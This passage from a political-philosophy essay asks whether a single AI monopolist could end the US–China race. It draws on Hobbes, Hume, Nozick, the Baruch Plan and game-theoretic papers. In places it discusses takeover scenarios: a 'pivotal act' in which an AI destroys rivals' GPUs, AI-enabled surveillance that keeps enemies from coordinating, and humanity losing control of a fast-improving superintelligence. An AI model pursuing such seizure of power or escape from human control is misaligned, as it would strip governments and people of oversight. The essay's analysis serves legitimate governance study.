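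The reply is a weaker argument for a sovereign over the United States and China than it first appears. Bull's states and the Somali clans did rely on force, but many parties held it. Each government could likewise punish the other's cheating by resuming its own program, imposing sanctions or, more dangerously, sabotaging data centers. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued that institutions can keep states cooperating even after the dominant power that founded them has declined, partly by providing reliable information about who is complying. An inspection agency for AI chips could provide that information without having authority over either government.

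Such a treaty could work if cheating required tens of thousands of chips for several months, because the other side would probably find out in time to respond. It would fail if a few hundred hidden chips and a better method were enough for a decisive strategic advantage. A common power would also have trouble finding those chips. To do better than a treaty, it would need the right to search laboratories and watch researchers inside both countries, which each government would have to grant.

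## Monopoly by agreement and monopoly by conquest

If governments won't grant a common power the right to search their laboratories, someone might take that right by force. Premise 4 holds that a single holder can gain control of the most powerful AI without setting off the conflict that its control would prevent. How plausible this is depends on how the holder gains control. Hobbes described two routes, agreement and force, and thought it made little difference which one people followed.

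### Institution and acquisition

Hobbes calls the peaceful route sovereignty by institution. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, a crowd of people promise one another to obey whichever person or assembly the majority chooses. The sovereign promises nothing, so it cannot break its word, and no subject can claim to be released from obedience on the grounds that it has ruled badly. Hobbes's practical reason for this is that if the sovereign had made a bargain and a subject accused it of cheating, nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute, and the two sides would have to fight.

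Sovereignty by acquisition comes from force. In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, a victor spares the people it has defeated, and they promise obedience in return. Hobbes thinks this differs from sovereignty by agreement only in that people submit because they fear the sovereign rather than one another. If fear made a promise void, he argues, nobody in any commonwealth would owe obedience. The sovereign therefore has the same rights either way. It cannot forfeit its power, its subjects may not punish it, and it alone judges what peace requires.

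Even so, Hobbes thinks the right to rule comes from the loser's promise to obey, not from victory alone. The loser makes this promise in exchange for his life and physical freedom. A prisoner in chains has promised nothing, so he may justly escape or even kill his captor. By this reasoning, a developer that disabled every rival's project by surprise would have no right to its rivals' obedience until they accepted its terms.

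### Hume on consent and force

David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation, without even a pretence of fair consent. People obeyed at first out of fear, and only with time came to see the usurper's family as their rightful rulers. Hume also rejected some philosophers' claim that people consent to a government by staying in the country, because a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages cannot freely choose to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can escape the captain's rule only by jumping into the sea.

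A small country could be in a similar position if the members of an AI consortium controlled all the advanced chips. It could refuse to join, but it might then lose hardware that its banks and hospitals depended on.

Pomona College's *Main Ideas* uses the example of surrender in war to defend promises made under threat. An army promises to lay down its weapons only because it would otherwise be destroyed, yet almost everyone would condemn it for using the truce to launch a surprise attack. Without such promises, the losing side would have to fight to the death. This is a good reason for a defeated state to keep its word, but it does not show that the victor had any right to attack.

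Hume called consent the best foundation for government, where it exists, but he thought people should obey even a government they never chose, because society could not survive otherwise. He gave the same reason for keeping promises, so basing obedience on a promise adds nothing. If he was right, an AI monopoly could be legitimate without everyone's agreement, but it would have to be necessary. Whether it is necessary depends mainly on premises 3 and 6.

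### How a promise could create a sovereign

Sovereignty by institution also seems circular. Hobbes says promises are worthless unless some power enforces them, yet his sovereign gets its power from promises. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018) points out that this doesn't explain how the sovereign becomes able to punish anyone. A treaty creating an AI authority would have the same problem, because governments would have to honour it before the authority was strong enough to make them.

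The philosopher Jean Hampton proposed an answer in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), which Zenzinger's *Critical Notice* reviews in detail. Hampton argued that people who cannot trust one another in ordinary dealings may still manage to set up a ruler, because the two problems have different payoffs. Once they have picked someone, anyone who refuses to submit faces the combined strength of the ruler and everyone who has submitted. Each person then does better by submitting, whatever the others do, so nobody has to rely on a promise.

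They still have to pick a ruler. In Hampton's account, two candidates each want to rule, but each would rather obey the other than have no ruler. The table gives A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| Any ruler is better than none | B backs A | B backs B |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs A** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A backs B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Once both back the same candidate, neither gains by switching, so the choice lasts without enforcement. They might agree on a candidate through negotiation, a side payment or repeated ballots, in which people first vote for themselves and then move to someone who can win. In *Consent and Democracy*, Hampton calls the result a governing convention. People consent to a ruler by going along with the convention, even if they never made an original promise.

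Scholars disagree about how much the choice of ruler matters. Russell Hardin thought that Hobbes's people could pick almost anyone, since they are roughly equal and mainly need to agree. Mikelman (2014), in *Electing the Leviathan*, replies that voters would care who could govern best. With AI, the choice could prevent any agreement. The United States and China might each prefer continued rivalry to a monopoly in the other's hands, which would change the payoffs:

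| No ruler is better than the rival | B backs A | B backs B |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs A** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **A backs B** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

Each side now does better by backing itself, whatever the other does, so they end up with no ruler. A neutral consortium might restore the first set of payoffs, but only if each government believed the other would not control it.

Zenzinger doubts that Hampton avoids the circularity. A sovereign needs people to enforce its orders at some risk to themselves, and everyone would rather others did it. Hampton replies that a person has reason to volunteer when the group is one short of the number it needs. Advanced AI might remove the difficulty, since a monopolist could use it in place of soldiers and police. But the monopolist would then also depend less on people going along with its rule, and their doing so is what sustains a governing convention.

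Zenzinger also doubts that short-sighted people would help create a sovereign. Hampton blames them for the state of nature, because prudent people cannot tell whom to trust and so become wary of everyone. But short-sighted people would not give up a vote today for peace later, so the prudent would have to create the sovereign themselves and force the rest to obey. They could do this only if there were many of them, in which case they might cooperate well enough without one.

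Zenzinger illustrates this with a calculation. If prudent people recognize one another half the time, they begin to cooperate when they make up more than 60% of the population. If they recognize one another 70% of the time, a share between 40% and 50% is enough. He counts some cases twice, which makes both thresholds a little too high, but better recognition does lower the share needed. In AI, inspections could help careful governments recognize one another. With better inspections, a sovereign would therefore be needed mainly where careful governments were in the minority, which is also where they would be least able to create one. However, governments are much less equal than Hobbes's individuals, so two careful superpowers might be able to restrain many reckless small states.

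### Nozick's dominant agency

The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to explain how a state could arise without a social contract. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines people in a state of nature who hire private agencies to protect them. Market pressure and economies of scale lead the agencies to merge voluntarily until one dominates an area (Essential Scholars, 2023). Nobody has to intend this result or violate anyone's rights.

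The dominant agency then forbids outsiders to judge and punish its clients by methods it considers too risky. According to *Minimal State*, the agency in effect has the final say over the use of force, since no other agency can resist it. Nozick calls this an ultraminimal state because it protects only its own clients. It becomes a minimal state when it also protects the outsiders it has restricted. He thinks it owes them this protection as compensation for forbidding something that might have harmed nobody. Similarly, if the law bars someone with epilepsy from driving because he might have a seizure, he should get help paying for other transport.

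Compensation matters so much to Nozick because he does not allow anyone to sacrifice one person for the good of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he denies there is any social entity whose gain could make up for a person's loss. On his view, someone who disarmed every other developer could not justify it just by showing that the world was safer on balance.

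The economist Murray Rothbard criticized Nozick's argument stage by stage in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, also argues that it fails at every step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick never considers what the dominant agency owes to a rival that uses reliable methods but has not proved them reliable. This gap is especially relevant to AI because nobody can yet prove that a frontier system is safe, so a monopolist would probably shut down some harmless projects.

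### Three routes to an AI monopoly

Each of these routes has an AI counterpart. Governments could create a consortium such as MAGIC by treaty. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could carry out a "pivotal act", using its AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. Or a company could become indispensable to its customers.

| Route | Who consents | Who loses the technology | What they get in return | What they can do if the holder breaks its word |
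|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty consortium | Governments that sign | Companies and governments outside the consortium | Safety, and for members a share of discoveries and profits | Withdraw and restart, if they still have chips and experts |
| Pivotal act | Nobody except the holder | Every other developer and state | Protection from other developers, and whatever the holder chooses to give | Very little |
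| Indispensable company | Customers, one purchase at a time | Rivals that fall behind | Protection, if the company will sell it to them | Change supplier or pass laws, while either still works |

MAGIC would give countries that could never win an AI race some influence over how the technology developed. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its scientific discoveries to cost little or nothing to share with another member. But its scientists would have to promise not to work on similar projects after leaving, so a member that withdrew might have trouble finding experts. A treaty could let members keep some chips in reserve as insurance against a broken promise, but larger reserves would make the monopoly less complete and cheating easier.

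Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, which he does not recommend as a plan, is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the type of chip used to train AI. testdrivenzen argues in *AI Researchers Don’t Understand the State* that any such act requires gaining control of every government on Earth, and doubts that governments would allow it. This probably overstates the control needed, since a developer could destroy data centers without governing the countries they are in. But the developer would have to stop any government that tried to rebuild them, and that government would reasonably see this as conquest. A pivotal act would therefore avoid a war only if it disarmed everyone before they could respond.

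The other states might find it hard to resist even afterwards. Hume observed that a usurper can rule a population a hundred times larger than his own following, because his enemies do not know one another's intentions. Someone who used advanced AI to monitor communications might keep enemies from learning one another's intentions for much longer.

A company might gain a monopoly more gradually. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes police forces and armies that need AI to protect people from other AI. The leading companies have recently been within a few months of each other, but if AI greatly sped up its own development, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous gap in ability. People might then need the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. As in Nozick's story, customers would have agreed to many separate purchases without agreeing to be governed. The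 company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons.

Governments can still stop a company before it reaches that point, as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic showed. If the police and army relied on AI that obeyed the company's chief executive, there might be nobody left to enforce such an order. The post therefore proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Both rules would need outside inspectors, and governments would have to adopt the rules while they could still enforce them.

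### A state that does not sign

Suppose ten states can build dangerous AI. Nine sign a treaty that gives a consortium the sole right to build it, and the tenth trains a system in secret. When the consortium finds out, it must either tolerate the project or coerce the tenth state into stopping.

Hobbes argues that people who join the assembly agree to accept the majority's choice, so it would be unjust for them to resist. Someone who never joined remains in the state of nature, where anyone may destroy him without injustice. On this view, the tenth state has broken no promise, and it does no wrong by training its system, nor does the consortium by attacking it. The treaty would bring peace among its members but leave them in a state of war with the outsider.

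Suppose that the secret project has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and that the consortium itself poses no risk. If the consortium tolerates the project for five years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10%. Suppose also that force would end the project at once but might start an equally disastrous war. Force would then be safer only if the chance of such a war was below about 10%.

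But other states may leave the treaty if one remains outside. The most nervous member might restart its program because of the tenth state, another might do so because there were now two outsiders, and so on until the treaty collapsed. If all ten states ran projects with the same 2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over five years would be about 64%. A consortium that expected the treaty to collapse in this way would be safer using force even if the chance of war was 60%. Fear of collapse could therefore make members much more willing to attack an outsider whose project is no more dangerous than before.

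The consortium's options also depend on who the outsider is. It could probably coerce a small state without starting a wider war, but it might have to tolerate or bargain with a nuclear power, as the United States had to after the Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan for atomic energy and built a bomb. The consortium would most need force against the outsiders most able to build dangerous AI, but these would usually be powerful ones, against which force is riskiest.

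The consortium would probably try milder measures before attacking. It might offer the tenth state a share of the benefits, then deny it chips, as MAGIC would do to any country that stayed out. If that failed, it could impose sanctions, sabotage the state's data centers and finally bomb them. The tenth state could give in at any stage by signing the same treaty as the others. Hobbes would treat its signature as binding even after the bombing, while Hume would probably stop counting the signature as consent at a much earlier stage. Even the original nine might not have signed freely if they knew what would happen to a state that refused. Hume notes that the Achaeans, whose democracy he considered the freest in the ancient world, forced some cities to join their league.

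Nozick's principle suggests paying the tenth state to stop, which could be far cheaper than a war. But if only that state were paid, the nine that had signed for nothing might wish they had held out too, and others might start projects to get paid. Paying all ten would remove that incentive but cost more. The consortium would be most likely to avoid conflict if all ten states joined without threats, but states that trusted one another that much might need only inspections.

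## The American atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years after it bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. This was a clearer lead than any AI developer has had. It offered to hand its monopoly to an international authority, while some Americans wanted to use force to keep it. The offer failed, the government never tried force, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

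### An international owner for atomic energy

American officials had early warning that the monopoly would be short. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe a September 1944 memo in which two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, predicted that other countries could catch up within four years. The two advisers also doubted that the United States could corner the world's supply of raw materials.

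In January 1946 the United Nations created a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission to look for a way to control atomic energy. The State Department official Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, oversaw a report on what the United States should propose. Consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it, and it came out in March.

The consultants thought that inspections alone could not work, because most steps toward nuclear power are also steps toward a bomb. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous activity, including research on weapons. Countries could run their own power plants on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed would be very hard to turn into explosives.

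This was a true monopoly, much closer to MAGIC than to an enforced ban. Its authority would also have a safeguard that MAGIC lacks: it would spread its plants among several countries, so that no government would get everything if the system collapsed and each seized what was on its soil.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On June 14, Baruch told the commission that it had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His plan kept the international authority but added punishments that the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered by proposing to ban the bomb first.

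| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns dangerous facilities | The international authority | The international authority, with mining and refining left to private firms | Individual states |
| What happens to American bombs | The United States gives them up in a late stage | The United States destroys them once the authority is established | The United States destroys them within three months |
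| Punishment for cheating | Not discussed | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Each country's own laws, with other sanctions to be studied |
| Security Council veto | Not discussed | Does not apply to punishments | Stays in force |

Baruch was in effect adding the means of enforcement that Hobbes thought every covenant needed. But the authority would have had no army, so it would have relied on its members' forces. Critics such as Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. Baruch spent much of the negotiation trying to abolish the veto, though this would not have made such a war any easier to win.

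In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for a report based largely on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, follows the negotiations through two more reports, until the General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had the bomb.

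### The dispute over who should go first

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted inspection and disarmament, but in opposite orders. The American plan would begin with a survey of uranium deposits, including those in the Soviet Union. An international authority would then take over mines and factories in stages, and the United States would give up its bombs near the end.

Bush defended this order on military grounds. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Acheson saw the early stages as a test of good faith that would let the United States stop if another country cheated.

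For the Soviets, passing this test meant giving up the secrecy that was their main protection. Wallace told Truman that they had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their atomic research and of their uranium. Under the plan, they would have had to disclose both while the United States kept its bombs and decided whether to proceed. A survey of Soviet mines and laboratories would also have given the United States targets for its bombers.

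The Soviet sequence would instead have exposed the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had a working system to check for hidden Soviet ones, while the Soviet army was still in the middle of Europe. In the autumn of 1946 Stalin accepted the principle of international inspection, but his diplomats later agreed only to periodic visits to declared sites. According to Wu, they almost ignored secret sites in their proposals.

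Hobbes's warning about the party that performs first therefore applied to both sides. Stages are supposed to make each step too small to be worth betraying, but these steps were hard to make small or equal. The Soviets could not have taken back the location of a mine once they had revealed it. Even after destroying its bombs, the United States would still have had the scientists who knew how to build more.

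A treaty on AI could run into the same problem. China would be handing over a list of targets for sabotage if it had to declare its data centers before the United States slowed its own projects. Shavit's proposed checks on chips would not remove this risk, because inspectors would still need to find the chips.

### Why the plan failed

Four explanations are common, and some are better supported than others. One is Soviet distrust. Stalin's government expected the United States and its allies to dominate any United Nations body, and foreign inspectors threatened a state that depended on secrecy. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran made each side more suspicious during 1946.

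Others blame the American terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviets had reason to see it that way, but Baruch was only partly to blame. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had already made a survey of raw materials the first step, and that term was among the riskiest for the Soviets to accept.

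Espionage is a weaker explanation. American officials knew about Soviet atomic spying from 1943, and historians disagree about how much it affected policy. The spying probably mattered more because it made the Baruch Plan easier for Stalin to refuse. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed its secrets to the Soviets, so they did not need a treaty to learn how to build a bomb.

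The best-supported explanation is that Stalin would not have stopped trying to build a bomb. He launched a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Gromyko had a reason to make his failed negotiation look hopeless, but the program's early start supports his claim.

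However, Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Stalin's refusal was partly a case of what Hobbes called diffidence, and American officials gave him grounds for it. By the middle of 1946, these officials had lost any hope they had in the plan, and both governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or Stalin's death in 1945.

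The failure supports premise 3, since two governments that could not trust each other failed to agree on restraint. But it counts at least as strongly against premise 4, because the same distrust kept them from creating a common power.

### Why the United States did not use force

The United States could have tried to stop the Soviet program by attacking it. Several generals, including Curtis LeMay, favored this, as did the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviets an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have their atomic facilities bombed.

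Bertrand Russell's position is harder to establish. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the scholar David Blitz, who says Russell wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. But someone who heard Russell speak recalled him arguing for a nuclear attack before the Soviets had the bomb. Russell later denied having supported preventive war. In a 1959 BBC interview, he said he had favored threatening war, and that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. The dispute is mainly about whether he wanted a war or only accepted the risk of one.

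The American arsenal was much weaker than these proposals suggest. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed they had 196 bombs, when the real number was about seven. The United States had 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. Secrecy was so tight that even Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were. Soviet atomic sites were scattered, and American planners did not know where many of their targets were.

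An attack would also have started a general war. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions after sending many soldiers home, and it would probably have overrun much of Europe and held it for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate millions of Soviet deaths and hundreds of thousands or more among American allies. Few Americans wanted another war so soon after World War II.

American leaders also thought they had more time. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviets lacked good uranium and could not use poor ore without a revolution in extraction methods. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the monopoly was already over. A government with a temporary lead in AI could make the same mistake, because force seems unnecessary while a government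 is far enough ahead to use it.

While it lasted, the monopoly gave the United States little control over events. In 1948, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Wu argues that the bomb was too destructive to be useful in such disputes. This is a problem for premise 5, since a sole holder can keep the peace only if others believe it will carry out its threats.

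A sole holder of very advanced AI might have fewer reasons for restraint. Dialogue Review summarizes Bostrom's argument that states rarely gamble everything on total victory, because they fear losing what they have and because their own members may rebel. A superintelligent system might have neither worry. If it could also disarm every rival without killing anyone, the main American objection to force would no longer apply. But nobody has shown that AI could do this, and a developer that wrongly believed its system was capable of it might start the kind of war that the United States avoided.

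### Lessons for AI and the limits of the comparison

Zaidi and Dafoe find it striking how far the Baruch Plan got. After Hiroshima, serious officials considered giving an international body powers that would have seemed absurd a few years before. A similar shock from AI could briefly make a monopoly politically possible, so its supporters would benefit from having a detailed plan ready. But that support might not last. Baruch and his team wanted only a deal that required no large concessions from the United States, and they gave up on international control altogether once the Soviets refused that deal.

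They also worry about secrecy, which kept officials from planning well and damaged trust between countries. It also failed to protect the bomb's secrets. Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who infers from Soviet spying that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader even if the leader had wartime security. That would leave little time for safety research at the end of a race, when Aschenbrenner hopes to use an American lead for that research.

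Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes from the same history that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful monopoly. But this history is only one case, and AI differs from atomic energy in at least four ways that affect how far the lessons apply.

1. Private companies build most frontier AI, while governments controlled atomic energy from the start. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford tracked. The US government could offer its own atomic plants to the United Nations, but it would first have to take AI away from companies and their shareholders.

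2. AI already has enormous commercial value. Nuclear power earned nothing in 1946, so a country that handed it over gave up mainly military strength and hopes of cheap electricity. An international owner of frontier AI would control a product that businesses use every day.

3. A thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished product. Fuchs could pass on only designs, and Stalin still had to build a huge industry to make the uranium and plutonium.

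4. AI has no clear threshold like the first atomic test. A bomb explodes or it doesn't, and American aircraft detected the Soviet test from its fallout. AI improves by degrees, so governments could argue for years about whether a system had become dangerous enough to trigger a treaty.

All four differences would make a monopoly on AI harder to establish or keep than the one Baruch proposed. The supply of advanced chips would make it easier, because it depends on a few companies, while uranium is found in many countries. But the United States tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium in the 1940s, and the Soviets built a bomb anyway. American officials who expect export controls to hold China back for a long time could be repeating Groves's mistake.

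### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments eventually settled for a partial oligopoly. In 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs but owns no bombs and cannot punish anyone by itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Other members promise to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

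The treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The five recognized powers still have their weapons, so many other governments regard the bargain as unfair.

No sovereign stands above the five nuclear powers. They agreed to restrain everyone else while continuing to deter one another, which Hobbes's argument does not predict. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, would have had to trust the United States, the only country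 that did.

This suggests that the United States and China would find it easier to agree on limits if neither had a large lead in AI. But a close race also tempts developers to cut safety, as Armstrong and colleagues' model shows. Nuclear parity was stable partly because a country that can survive an attack and retaliate gains little from more bombs, and nobody has identified a similar limit on the value of more AI. Hatz describes a proposal called "NPT+", in which a few states would keep advanced AI, accept rules on its use and share the benefits with the rest. The other states would accept much the same bargain as the non-nuclear members of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the nuclear members of that treaty still haven't disarmed as promised.

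## How a bid for monopoly can worsen the race

The main objection to premise 4 is that anyone trying to become sovereign is just another party in the state of nature until they succeed. A bid for monopoly is an attempt to become the only holder of the most powerful AI. The bidder may intend to end the race, but rivals see a competitor trying to gain power over them, and they can respond by speeding up their own work, stealing the bidder's work or attacking the bidder.

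### The security dilemma and preventive war

Scholars of international relations describe a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. The United States might tighten security around its AI research only to keep out thieves. But the Chinese government could then no longer tell how far the research had got, and might hide and speed up its own in case the Americans were close to a breakthrough. That would alarm American officials in turn, even if neither government wanted to dominate the other.

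A bid for monopoly is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding, because its aim is to leave everyone else without the technology. The bidder can only promise to treat them well afterwards.

The political scientist James Fearon explained in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, why such a promise may not be enough. War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one is that each side hides its weaknesses or exaggerates its strength to get a better deal. Another is a commitment problem, in which a party that will soon be stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength. A declining state may then start a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning. Even if it doesn't expect an attack, it may fear the terms it would have to accept in peacetime once it was weak.

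Suppose, for example, that everything at stake between two states is worth 1 and that each now has half. One of them is about to gain an AI monopoly.

1. If its rival fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything, but the war costs it 0.2. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.
2. If the rival accepts the monopoly, it keeps 0.5 if the monopolist leaves its half alone and only 0.05 if not. When the chance of good treatment is q, accepting is worth 0.5q + 0.05(1 − q).
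3. Accepting is at least as good as fighting when 0.05 + 0.45q ≥ 0.3, so q must be at least 0.25/0.45, or about 56%.

If the war also costs the bidder 0.2, both sides would be better off with a promise that the monopolist kept. But once the bidder has a monopoly, it can take 0.95 instead of 0.5, and its rival knows this in advance. Compensating the rival beforehand might not help either, because the monopolist could take the payment back.

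The confidence that the rival needs depends heavily on the numbers:

| Change to the example | Value of fighting | Confidence needed to prevent war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 56% |
| War costs the rival only 0.1 | 0.4 | 78% |
| The rival has a 30% chance of winning | 0.1 | 11% |
| A harsh monopolist would leave the rival 0.2 | 0.3 | 33% |

### Whether a future monopolist can promise restraint

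In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could give its rivals that confidence. They define "trampling" as exploiting a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. To find out which promises a rival should believe, they use a signaling game, in which one player has private information and the other tries to infer it from the first player's actions.

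1. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses how costly a signal of restraint to send.
2. Its rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c.
3. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploitation costs the rival V<sub>B</sub>, which is more than c. An aggressive leader gains V<sub>D</sub> by it and a restrained one gains nothing.

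A rival learns nothing from a signal that requires the same sacrifice whatever the leader does later. An aggressive leader wants to avoid a war at least as much as a restrained one does, because it has more to gain afterwards, so it will make the same sacrifice to look peaceful. Neither a single large sacrifice nor a promise to keep making sacrifices for years can therefore show the rival that the leader is restrained.

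Signals can work if they attach a penalty to exploitation itself. A leader might risk a penalty, such as damage to its reputation, that applies only if it breaks its promise, or hand over a deposit that it gets back only if it keeps its promise. Either method can prevent war if the penalty or deposit is worth at least V<sub>D</sub>, because even an aggressive leader then gains nothing by exploiting its rival. In the example above, the monopolist would gain 0.45 by taking most of its rival's half, so the penalty would have to be at least 0.45.

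Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would matter much to a state that no longer needed other countries, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. They find deposits more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, where the hosts could seize or destroy them if it attacked anyone. However, a deposit that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made rich, and a monopolist might be able to take its chips back by force.

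A sincere promise may also not outlast the leaders who made it. Suppose there is a chance p that the leading state will want to exploit its advantage despite the penalty. Its rival will hold off only if p is no more than c/V<sub>B</sub>. In the example, the rival loses 0.2 by fighting and 0.45 if the monopolist exploits it, so it will tolerate a risk of up to 44%, the complement of the earlier 56% threshold.

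More ambitiously, the United States could build AI systems that were unable or unwilling to help dominate anyone. To trust this, rivals would have to check every known system, rule out secret ones and make sure that none could help design a successor without the same limits. Nobody can yet make these checks reliably.

Patell and Guest suggest smaller steps for the near future and hope that several together would be enough. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave. Another is to require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording of that requirement would matter. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI weapons might meet neither condition. Some steps could backfire. New rules for secret weapons programs,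 for instance, might lead rivals to think that an AI weapon was close.

Uncertainty makes restraint easier to demonstrate. A rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would abuse one. If the rival in the example gives each of these three claims a 75% chance and treats them as independent, it sees about a 42% risk of exploitation and holds off. If it gives each an 80% chance, the risk rises to about 51% and it fights.

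Rivals would have most reason to fight a monopolist that promised them nothing, which is awkward for a follower of Hobbes, whose sovereign promises its subjects nothing. A monopolist that let other countries hold its chips would frighten them less, but they could then punish it, so it would not be a sovereign in Hobbes's sense.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, but argue that both count against racing.

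1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, the technology must arrive in a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence.
2. States act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A rival will therefore see the leader's project as a threat to its existence, and may risk a limited attack on data centers or chip factories to stop it.
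4. If the leader avoids an attack, it may lose control of a system that can overpower any army and that improved too quickly for anyone to work out how to control it.
5. If the leader keeps control, the few people in charge of the system will have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country.
6. Well-informed states would therefore prefer that nobody raced, and will race only if they expect others to.

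Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might avoid an attack and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might work in secret, but such a large project would be hard to hide. Its rivals might hold off because they still expected to win, but only if the race was so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Better security would not solve the problem. It would stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the leader's models, but that would give them more reason to attack.

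The argument makes a good case that a state cannot count on both a decisive prize and a passive rival, but its conclusion that states would rather nobody raced is less secure. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this preference with a stag hunt in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is even an 11% chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect inspections would be enough to justify holding back.

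But in another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States decides to build superintelligence. It sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds, and a 20% risk that China will build if it does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. By that reasoning, it would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. The example leaves out war and political upheaval at home, which Katzke and Futerman think would change the answer. How much these risks change it depends largely on how likely a rival is to attack.

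### Reasons to doubt a preventive war

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing. They warn that the United States could lose, that the race could start a war, and that humanity could lose control of the winner's AI. But they are less sure that a rival would start a preventive war. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a project, and bombing data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looked harmless.

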